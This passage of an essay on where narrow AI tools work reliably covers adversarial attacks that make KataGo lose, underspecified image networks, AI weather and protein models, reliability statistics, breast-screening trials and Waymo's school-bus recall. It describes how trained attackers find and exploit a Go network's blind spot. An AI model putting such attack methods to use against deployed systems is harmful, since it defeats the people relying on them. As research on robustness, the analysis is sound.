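| KataGo after nine rounds | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 42% |
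| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The visits column matters because more search makes KataGo harder to beat. The 27% comes from *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, and is the win rate of the same attacker that won 65% when KataGo searched less. One attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The defences made attacks harder and more resource-intensive, but none of them made KataGo safe from an attacker who was willing to retrain.

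More recently, Ju, Wu and colleagues reduced the weakness further by combining convolutional and transformer layers. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, they report that this cut the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% across 24 games supplied by Wang's team. But those games came from the old attacker, and KataGo networks have previously resisted an old attack and then lost to a retrained one. KataGo has since moved to transformers too. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but gives no results against trained attackers.

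Wu doesn't consider the problem solved. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. But ring fights vary in the number of liberties on each side, the size of the enclosed spaces and the number of groups involved, so there are more combinations than anyone can cover. He expects some "needle-in-a-haystack weaknesses" to remain.

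### Failures that chance finds and failures that an opponent finds

Go players can reasonably reply that these attacks matter little for ordinary use. Most of the successful ones exploit versions of one weakness, as Tseng and colleagues acknowledge, and ordinary games rarely expose it. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games could go years without meeting such a position. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and average strength is what matters to someone studying the game.

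The reply is correct about students, but it depends entirely on who chooses the positions. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the research for general readers, notes that the positions are rare in human games but that a simple strategy creates them reliably. Wu estimates that fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000 contains a dangerous ring, but KataGo lost 973 games in 1,000 against the cyclic adversary. The adversary changed only the operational profile, not the network or its failure region.

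A tool's maker can learn from ordinary use about failures that happen by chance, but very little about failures that someone could find by looking for them. Unlike a radiologist's patients, people who write spam, commit insurance fraud or hide military vehicles try to mislead detection software, and they can keep trying until something works.

Some failure regions are also harder for an opponent to reach than others. *Positional adversarial training* describes Pelrine's attempts to copy each attack by hand. He managed the gift attack only against KataGo at a single visit per move, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He won with one version of the ring attack only after more than 20 failed attempts, but won with the larger ring on his third try, at 4,096 visits. A person may have little success with a weakness that a trained program exploits in nine games out of ten, at least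 without practice.

### Equally good networks that fail differently

A tool can have failure regions even when no opponent is trying to make it fail. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The copies performed nearly the same on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 0.1 percentage points.

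The researchers then gave all 50 a stress test, which is a test on inputs altered in a particular way. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 24 times as large as before. Some copies were noticeably more accurate than others, and a buyer could not have identified them from the standard test. The team found a similar pattern in networks that diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on familiar cameras differed more on a type of camera missing from the training data.

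D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different networks fit the training data and do equally well on the test, and random details determine which one the developer gets. Image networks have improved a great deal since 2020, so those percentages are out of date. The same reasoning still applies to any test, however good the networks become, because a test can't distinguish two networks that differ only on inputs it doesn't contain. Those two networks could be versions of one product from before and after retraining.

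### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasters now use neural networks that learn from decades of past weather and contain no equations of physics. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a network can forecast a storm stronger than any it learned from. The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather records from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data. Another learned from data without tropical cyclones of Category 3, 4 or 5, the strongest on the five-step scale, and further versions lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

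All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather and differed only on storms. The version trained without strong cyclones from anywhere in the world could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately, and predicted storms that were too weak. The average again hid the failure, because strong cyclones cover a tiny part of the world for a few days a year and barely affect a global score.

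The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did better. They showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned about such storms from other oceans. This surprised the researchers, since the inputs contain plenty of information about location and a network could easily have tied what it learned to one place.

A cautious engineer who had no Atlantic storms to train on would probably have excluded the Atlantic from the operating envelope, even though the model had some skill there. The same engineer might have allowed stronger storms everywhere else, assuming that a strong storm is much like a weak one with faster winds. For the version trained without any strong storms, that assumption would have been wrong where a mistake was most dangerous.

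The experiment used only one model, and the researchers deliberately removed the storms from its training data. Working forecast systems are trained on Category 5 storms, so the comparable danger for them is a storm that breaks the historical record. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other AI weather models because those models learn in similar ways, but the experiment did not test this.

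### Drug molecules that stay where they shouldn't

Chemists can test a tool even when nobody has recorded the right answer, because some answers are physically impossible. Programs like AlphaFold 3 take descriptions of a protein and a ligand (a small molecule, such as a drug, that attaches to the protein) and predict how the two fit together. They learn from structures that laboratories have already measured, and they score well on standard tests.

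*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether four of these programs respond to changes that should destroy the fit. One test used CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The ATP sits in a pocket of the enzyme, held in place by the surrounding amino acids, the building blocks of the protein. The researchers replaced all of those amino acids with glycine, the smallest one, which removes most of what holds the ATP. All four programs still put the ATP in the pocket.

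The next test used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that leaves no room in the pocket for ATP. The programs still tended to place ATP there, and some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The simplest explanation is that the programs matched the enzyme and ligand to examples in their training data and reproduced the arrangement found there.

Chemists are unlikely to order a protein with every contact replaced at once, so these results don't give an error rate for normal work. But drug researchers often need to know how a single mutation will affect a drug, for example when a tumour becomes resistant, and a program that misses the effect of ten mutations may well miss the effect of one. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary cases in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* They collected 2,600 measured structures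 released after the programs' training data ended, and found that accuracy fell as the structures became less similar to the training examples. Users can therefore partly judge where a program will work by measuring how similar a new protein and ligand are to known ones. But similarity only predicts accuracy on average, and the altered CDK2 looked very similar to the original.

### Tools that report their own reliability

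Some tools do give their users a useful indication of where they work. AlphaFold 2, the earlier program that predicts the shape of a protein on its own, gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The public database of AlphaFold's predictions labels scores above 90 as very high and scores below 50 as very low. The score comes from a part of the network that was trained to predict how closely each piece of a predicted structure would match the measured one.

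In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) compared the program's confidence score with its actual accuracy on 10,795 protein chains with known structures. The two had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The fitted line was also close to ideal, since a chain with a score of 80 had an actual accuracy of about 79 on average. A biologist can therefore rely on the confident parts of a prediction and treat the rest as a guess. Low scores can also be informative, because they often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape.

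This is strong evidence that people can sometimes tell where a network is reliable. AlphaFold's developers didn't have to describe its competence region in words, because the score attached to each answer largely serves the same purpose. But the score also comes from a trained network and has its own competence region. The test on 10,795 chains showed that the score works well for similar proteins. Even in that test, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.76, so some chains had good scores and poor accuracy.

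KataGo is an example of these exceptions. Its estimate of who is winning is a kind of confidence score, and players routinely use it to analyse their games. In the games against the cyclic adversary, that estimate was above 99% while KataGo was heading for defeat. Its misjudgement of the ring of stones affected both its moves and its confidence, so the confidence score couldn't serve as a check on the moves.

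### Opaque or only unmapped

Part of the competence region is hard to see because nobody has looked. Sun and colleagues found a clear boundary by retraining a model without certain storms, and Masters and colleagues found another by changing a few letters in the description of a protein. KataGo's ring weakness went unnoticed for three years until a trained attacker found it, and club players can now describe it in a sentence. In each case, researchers with a good idea and enough computing power mapped a piece of the region.

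Other parts stay hidden even after much effort. Researchers know that KataGo has misjudged rings, but they can't list which rings it still misjudges. Training it on more examples reduces these failures without showing where they end. Go is also one of the easiest places to search for failures, because the rules are exact, a computer can play thousands of games overnight, and every game has a known winner. To search an X-ray tool the same way, a hospital would need new patients and an expert diagnosis for each.

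Even an accurate description of where a tool works may be impossible to use as an operating condition. "Reliable for storms up to Category 2" would describe the weakest version of FourCastNet fairly well, but forecasters run the model to find out how strong a storm will become, so they can't check that condition beforehand.

The premise that engineers know a narrow tool's scope is therefore too strong when "scope" means competence. They can measure how well a tool does on a particular mix of cases and find some of its failures, but they can rarely establish that they have found them all. After nine rounds of repairs, the hardened version of KataGo won almost every game against each attacker it had trained against, but lost 42% of its games to the next attacker.

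## What can be shown about risk without knowing the competence region

A hospital can measure how often an X-ray tool fails on its own mix of patients without mapping the tool's competence region. Car insurers work in a similar way. An insurer can't tell which of its customers will crash next year, but it can predict fairly well how many will, which is enough to set a premium. Even so, the case for narrow tools and much of the criticism of it rest on the assumption that engineers can't show a tool is safe unless they know where it works.

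### A limit from tests alone

Suppose staff draw n of the hospital's X-rays at random, run the tool on each, and compare the results with expert diagnoses. Let p be the unknown probability that the tool fails on an X-ray drawn this way. If the cases are independent, the probability that the tool has no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n.

A tool with a high failure rate probably won't survive a long test. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set that probability to 5%:

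(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

A test of 300 X-rays without a failure therefore puts an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate (the exact number needed is 299), and 3,000 without a failure puts it at about 0.1%. These limits have 95% confidence, meaning that a tool with a failure rate above the limit would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. If the tool fails once in n X-rays, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if it fails twice, to about 6.3/n, so a test with a few failures still gives a useful limit.

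This derivation does not use the competence region. The rate p already includes every failure region the hospital's patients fall into, suspected or not, weighted by how often they fall into it. A safety case can therefore rest on a measured failure rate and does not always require knowing where the tool works.

The derivation does require that the test cases come from the real operational profile, that the tool stay the same, that somebody recognise a failure when it happens, and that the cases be independent. If 300 X-rays come from 30 patients with ten images each, and the tool gets either all or none of a patient's images right, the hospital has in effect run only 30 tests and the limit is about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses this by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a run fails given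 that the previous run failed.

### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse.

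Even this is optimistic, because it assumes a perfect record. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of driving it without a death. A car ten times safer would have about a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock also worked out what a developer needs when some failures occur. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 observed deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate at the human rate.

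| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than human, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

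All the distances are for 95% confidence, and at the distance in the last row the developer would also have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure. A developer could use them to draw conclusions about deaths, but only by assuming that the car's crashes are about as deadly as those of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars, a larger fleet than any they knew of in 2016, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. At that rate, 3,000 cars would need about five months, so time is no longer a strong objection for a company with a large fleet. But the company would have to collect most of those miles on public roads, after the decision that the evidence was supposed to inform.

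The developer would also have to keep the car unchanged while the test miles accumulate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list comment by the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who thinks the RAND conclusion is right but notes that the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A developer can't simply add the miles together if it changes the driving software every month or moves the fleet from Phoenix to Boston.

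### Very low failure rates

Strigini had worked on a harder version of this problem decades earlier. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By their figures, that rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement excluded software faults, which they considered unreasonable wherever engineers quantify the other risks.

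Under the 3/n rule, showing by testing that a system fails at most once per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Running many machines at once would shorten the wait, but they would still need to run for three billion hours in total.

Developers who fix each fault as they find it get smaller gains in reliability as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini used test records from a military-style command and control system to estimate its mean time to the next failure at several points. Between the 40th and 130th failures, that estimate rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The gains shrink because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused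 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also add a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is another long run without failures. This is especially a problem for neural networks, because retraining can change a network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the repair.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice and backup systems built to different designs. Combining them supports stronger claims than testing alone, but in their view still falls short of the most demanding requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

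Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objecting to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can do. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. Staff score an X-ray tool against experts' diagnoses, so the second doubt applies to those experts. If they are wrong once in 200 cases, no number of tests scored this way will establish a failure rate of one in a million.

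### Starting from prior confidence

The 3/n rule leaves out anything known about a tool before the test. Assessors usually know something, for example that the maker's last four products worked well. With Bayesian statistics, they can include this knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update the prior as results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may make the tool look better than it is.

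*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor. The method then searches all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is initially confident, with probability θ, that the failure rate is no higher than a goal g. She wants to show that it is below a looser limit L. The worst prior that fits her belief puts all of θ exactly at g, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the rest just above L, where a bad tool has the best chance of passing. After n tests without a failure, her confidence that the rate is below L is at least

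θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n].

Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 0.1% and the limit is 1%. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the tool meets the goal needs 83 tests without a failure to become 95% confident that it meets the limit, compared with 299 under the ordinary rule. If she starts out only 50% confident, she needs 326.

The saving comes entirely from the initial 90%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly argues that assessors of driverless cars could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount if they already had fairly high confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) surveys this work and describes several ways to gain such confidence. Assessors can draw on the record of similar earlier systems, or carry evidence over from an old version of a car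 to a new one if they can assume the new one is an improvement. Another approach, "confidence bootstrapping", starts with a limited deployment and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next step.

These methods make good use of scarce data, but they assume that a new version improves on the old one, which is hard to defend for a retrained network. As with D'Amour and colleagues' image networks, a new version with equal or better average performance could easily be worse in some cases, and we could not detect this from a prior built on the old version's record.

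### When the mix of patients changes

Suppose the X-ray tool has a failure region that a hospital meets once in 10,000 uses. It might consist of patients with an old type of surgical implant in the chest. Before adopting the tool, the hospital tests it on 10,000 random cases. The probability that none of them comes from the failure region is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

Testers who include such a patient may still see no failure, because the tool may not fail on every one. If it fails on half, the region causes one failure in 20,000 uses, and there is about a 61% chance that it causes none during the test.

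At this hospital the omission hardly matters. The region adds 0.01% × 50% = 0.005% to the failure rate, or two or three failures a year if the tool reads 50,000 images annually. If the test found no failures, the hospital can correctly claim a failure rate below 0.03%.

A specialist chest clinic then adopts the same tool, relying on the same test. The implant is much more common there, and the failure region makes up 1% of use. The region now adds 1% × 50% = 0.5% to the failure rate, a hundred times what it added at the first hospital, and causes about 250 failures in 50,000 images. Although the first hospital ran its test honestly and did the arithmetic correctly, the added 0.5% is nearly 17 times the limit it established.

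If a share q of uses falls in some region and the tool fails on a fraction e of them, the region adds q × e to the failure rate. Testing bounds the sum of these products only for the mix of uses tested, so the 3/n limit applies only to that mix. Someone who knew the regions could use the clinic's own shares to calculate the new total before the first patient arrived. Without that knowledge, the clinic has to run a new test on its own patients.

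### Testing every combination

A maker who wants to sell to many hospitals might try to avoid this problem by testing the tool separately on every kind of patient. If it passes in each group, the mix of patients at each hospital shouldn't matter.

If the maker describes each case by 12 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the patient is lying down or has a pacemaker, there are 2^12 = 4,096 groups, and each further attribute doubles that number. Showing that the failure rate in one group is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, so covering every group takes 299 × 4,096, or about 1.2 million tests. Each test image needs an expert diagnosis. Some groups are also very rare. If one patient in 100,000 belongs to a group, finding 299 of them means looking through about 30 million patients.

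Even 1.2 million clean tests would not justify 95% confidence in the whole collection. A group with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if all 4,096 groups were that bad, roughly 200 would still pass. To be 95% confident in every group at once, the maker would need about 1,126 clean tests in each, or 4.6 million in total.

Engineers can run far fewer tests by checking attributes two at a time. With a well-balanced design, about 1,200 tests are enough to try every pair of attribute values 300 times. But this only works if failures depend on no more than two attributes together. That is an assumption about the shape of the failure region, and the maker turned to testing because it didn't know that shape.

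Each group can also contain a failure region. A 1% limit on a group's failure rate still allows the tool to fail every time on a subgroup that makes up nearly 1% of the group. If a clinic treats mostly that subgroup, the tool will fail on most of its patients despite having passed in every group. To split off the subgroup, the maker has to find an attribute that describes it, which may be as hard to guess as KataGo's rings were.

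### A large trial in breast screening

Some of the best evidence for a narrow medical tool comes from a trial that did not test where the tool works. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites in south-west Sweden and randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe.

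In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with higher scores. It returned no score for 368 examinations (0.7%).

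Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, an increase of 29%. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4% of women. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings for the AI group.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, since some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the main outcome. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, including those the screening missed. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers.

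Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the result after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of cancers found at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Share of women without cancer correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

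The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so the new method passed. The interval includes 1, and the difference between 82 and 93 cases could easily be due to chance, so ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) goes too far in presenting this as a 12% reduction. The trial does show that the hospitals could cut almost half of the readings without a large increase in missed cancers.

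The share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. Doctors found 420 screening and interval cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, though random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number to begin with. Some of the extra 65 probably have counterparts in the control group that a later screening will find, and a few might never have caused harm.

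The researchers didn't need to know which mammograms Transpara misreads to get these results. Randomisation gave both groups the same mix of women, so any kind of mammogram it misreads appeared as often as it would in ordinary screening. The researchers counted cancers instead of checking the AI's answers one by one. They also tested Transpara and the radiologists together, which is what a health service needs to know about.

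The trial may have included cancers from a failure region. Hernström and colleagues found more of most types of cancer in the AI group, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. A Spanish study had found a similar pattern. But an earlier study of past mammograms did not support the idea that the AI gives these cancers lower scores, and the difference between 31 and 40 is small enough to be chance. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial did not settle whether the AI misses more of these cancers. It provides almost no evidence about rarer failures. A failure region that affects one woman in 10,000 would have included about five women in the AI group, and most likely none of them had cancer.

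### Other scanners and other women

MASAI took place in one country, with one model of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Hernström and colleagues didn't record ethnicity, although they note that up to 35% of the population they invited had an immigrant background. A Swedish region with the same equipment can probably rely on the result, but it is much weaker evidence for a country with different machines and less experienced radiologists.

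The software has also changed since the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past examinations and finds that the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the two were practically the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version looks better, but the evidence for it comes from past examinations, and only version 1.7 was tested in the trial.

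A British study of a different system shows that a change of scanner can affect an AI's results. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past NHS examinations. The AI would have recalled 6.3% of women for further checks after images from an older Hologic scanner, but 10.9% after images from a newer Hologic model. If the approved operating conditions had listed only "Hologic scanners", they would have covered both models.

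The researchers then ran the AI at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used data from 2016 to set the threshold score at which it recommends a recall. At the two screening services involved, it recommended recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. It had ranked suspicious images above normal ones about as well as before, so the fault was in the threshold and not in the network's ability to tell them apart.

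This failure was fairly easy to notice because too many recalls show up within days. A shift toward too few recalls would have led to missed cancers, which could take years to appear in Britain, where women are screened every three years.

### Frequency, detection and severity

A failure rate is only part of a risk. The expected harm from one use of a tool is

frequency of failure × share of failures not caught × severity of an uncaught failure.

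The equation is exact if "severity" means the average harm from failures that people don't catch, which may be higher than the average for all failures. Suppose the X-ray tool reads 50,000 images a year and fails on 1% of them, and staff catch 80% of the failures in time. That leaves 100 uncaught failures a year. If the tool only reorders the reading queue and the longest possible delay is six hours, the total delay is at most 600 hours across 100 patients.

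Uncertainty about the competence region affects the first factor, the failure rate. If the tool moves to a clinic where a hidden failure region adds 0.5 percentage points to that rate, and staff still catch 80% of failures, the 600 hours become 900. An effect bound limits the third factor, the delay per failure, at every site, so even if the tool failed on every image at the new clinic, no patient would wait more than six extra hours.

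The bound also determines how much testing a hospital needs. If the effect bound is B and the hospital accepts an expected harm of H per use, a failure rate below H/B is low enough even if nobody catches any failures. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is this low takes about 3B/H tests without a failure. With a bound of six hours and an acceptable average of 0.06 hours per image, the hospital needs 300 tests. With a bound of 60 hours, it needs 3,000. The missile-warning classifier would need far more tests than anyone could run.

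## Deployment monitoring as a substitute

A maker who can't say where a tool fails could release it anyway, watch it closely and fix each problem as it turns up. Many software companies already work like this. Whether monitoring can replace a reliable account of where the tool works depends on how many failures happen before someone notices one, and on whether the fix works.

### What an operator can watch

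A hospital that uses the hypothetical X-ray tool can record the images that go in, the answers that come out, and what later happens to the patients.

Checking inputs is quick and needs no diagnoses. If bedside images rise from 5% to 20% of the hospital's work, a daily count will show the change. But the count won't show that the tool reads bedside images badly, and staff who never suspected that posture affects the tool have no reason to keep one. Software can also compare new images with the training data and flag any that look unfamiliar, without anyone having to name an attribute. However, this check can miss errors on inputs that look very familiar, such as the altered proteins that misled AlphaFold 3 and similar programs.

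Outputs are just as easy to record. During the London test of Google's mammography AI, staff could see within about two weeks that it was recommending too many recalls. Tracking outputs can reveal errors when they mostly go in one direction. If the X-ray tool starts to miss 20 collapsed lungs a month and raises 20 extra false alarms, the share of images it flags stays the same.

Only outcomes reveal failures directly. For example, the tool passes a patient's image as normal in the morning, and that night the patient comes back short of breath and a doctor finds a collapsed lung that was already visible in the image. This evidence can take years to arrive, as with interval cancers, and may never arrive if the patient goes to another hospital or recovers without treatment.

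A hospital can also know about almost all of a tool's false alarms but very few of the cases it misses, which are usually more dangerous. A doctor looks at each image the tool flags and soon finds out whether the alarm was false, but the images it passes may get no further check.

### How many failures come first

Suppose someone recognises each failure with probability d, independently of the others. Let N be the number of failures up to and including the first one that anyone recognises. At least one failure has to happen. With probability d someone recognises it and the count stops there. Otherwise the operator knows no more than before, and the count starts again:

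E[N] = 1 + (1 − d) × E[N], so E[N] = 1/d.

If staff recognise 10% of failures, ten happen on average by the time they recognise one. This average does not depend on the tool's failure rate, because a lower rate only spreads the ten failures over a longer time. In a hospital that processes 50,000 images a year, a problem that causes one failure per 1,000 images affects ten patients in about ten weeks, and a problem that causes one per 100,000 affects ten patients in 20 years.

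Ten is only the average. The probability that the first k failures all go unrecognised is (1 − d)^k, or about 5% when d = 10% and k = 28. So roughly one hospital in twenty would miss all of its first 28 failures.

Recognising one failure is often not enough, because people expect even a good tool to make some mistakes. If staff need to recognise three similar failures before they suspect a pattern, the expected number of failures rises to 3/d, or 30 when d is 10%. Repairs can also fail. If each recognised failure leads to a repair that works with probability s, and an unsuccessful repair changes nothing, the expected number is 1/(d × s). With s at 50% and the same d, that is 20 failures, plus any that occur during repairs.

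These figures are for a single failure region. If a tool has 50 unrelated regions, about 500 failures will happen before staff have recognised a failure from each.

The hospital can raise d by paying experts to check a random sample of cases. But checking 10% of cases finds at most 10% of the failures, and somewhat fewer because experts make mistakes. To bring the expected number down to two, the hospital would have to check at least half of cases, which would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

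An effect bound shows whether 1/d failures are tolerable. If no failure can do more harm than B, the expected harm up to and including the first recognised failure is at most B/d. For an X-ray tool that can delay a reading by at most six hours, with d at 10%, the expected total delay is at most 60 hours, spread over an average of ten patients. For the missile-warning classifier, d is practically 1 because everyone would recognise a false alarm that started a war, but even one such failure is intolerable.

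Operators can sometimes detect a dangerous behavior before it causes harm, because many dangerous acts harm nobody. Suppose a driverless car sometimes breaks a particular traffic rule, and one violation in 1,000 injures somebody. If cameras catch 10% of the violations, about ten will happen by the time one is caught, and the chance of an injury among those ten is about 1%. Monitoring should therefore work better for road traffic than for most other uses, at least when the dangerous act is easy to see.

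### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's taxis drive without human supervision in several American cities, but only within limited areas and conditions. School buses are part of ordinary weekday traffic in these cities, so the taxis regularly encounter them within those limits. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and on down the other side. NHTSA had no other incidents on file, but Waymo's cars were driving about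 two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been others.

School districts had recorded many more. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta's public schools since May. In Texas, where buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, the school district Austin ISD (2025) wrote to Waymo on 20 November about 19 violations since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

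Waymo's own monitoring also found such events, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It detected the first known one on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers traced an increase in these events to a software release dated 20 August that had reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

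The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features existed before August without causing this behaviour. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on to make room. The update had changed the system's competence region, and no one could have seen this from a list of permitted roads and weather.

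Waymo decided on 30 October to release a software fix outside its normal schedule, and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall covering those cars on 10 December. The recall report links the problem to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

Up to this point, monitoring had worked fairly well. Engineers had found a specific cause, and nobody had been hurt. The last update came eight weeks after the first known event. At Austin's average of 1.5 violations a week, about 12 would have occurred there in that time.

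### After the repair

Waymo told Austin's school district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place, but five of the 19 violations happened after that letter. The district did not believe the problem was solved. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

Those five violations don't prove that the correction failed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the new software, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old version. But the district had reason to distrust a reassurance given before the installation was finished.

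On 24 November Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those hours or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo would not suspend service because it believed the correction was sufficient. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* quotes the district as saying that Waymo "refused to cease operations". The district added that by 1 December Waymo had received a 20th citation, after the date on which it said it had fixed the problem.

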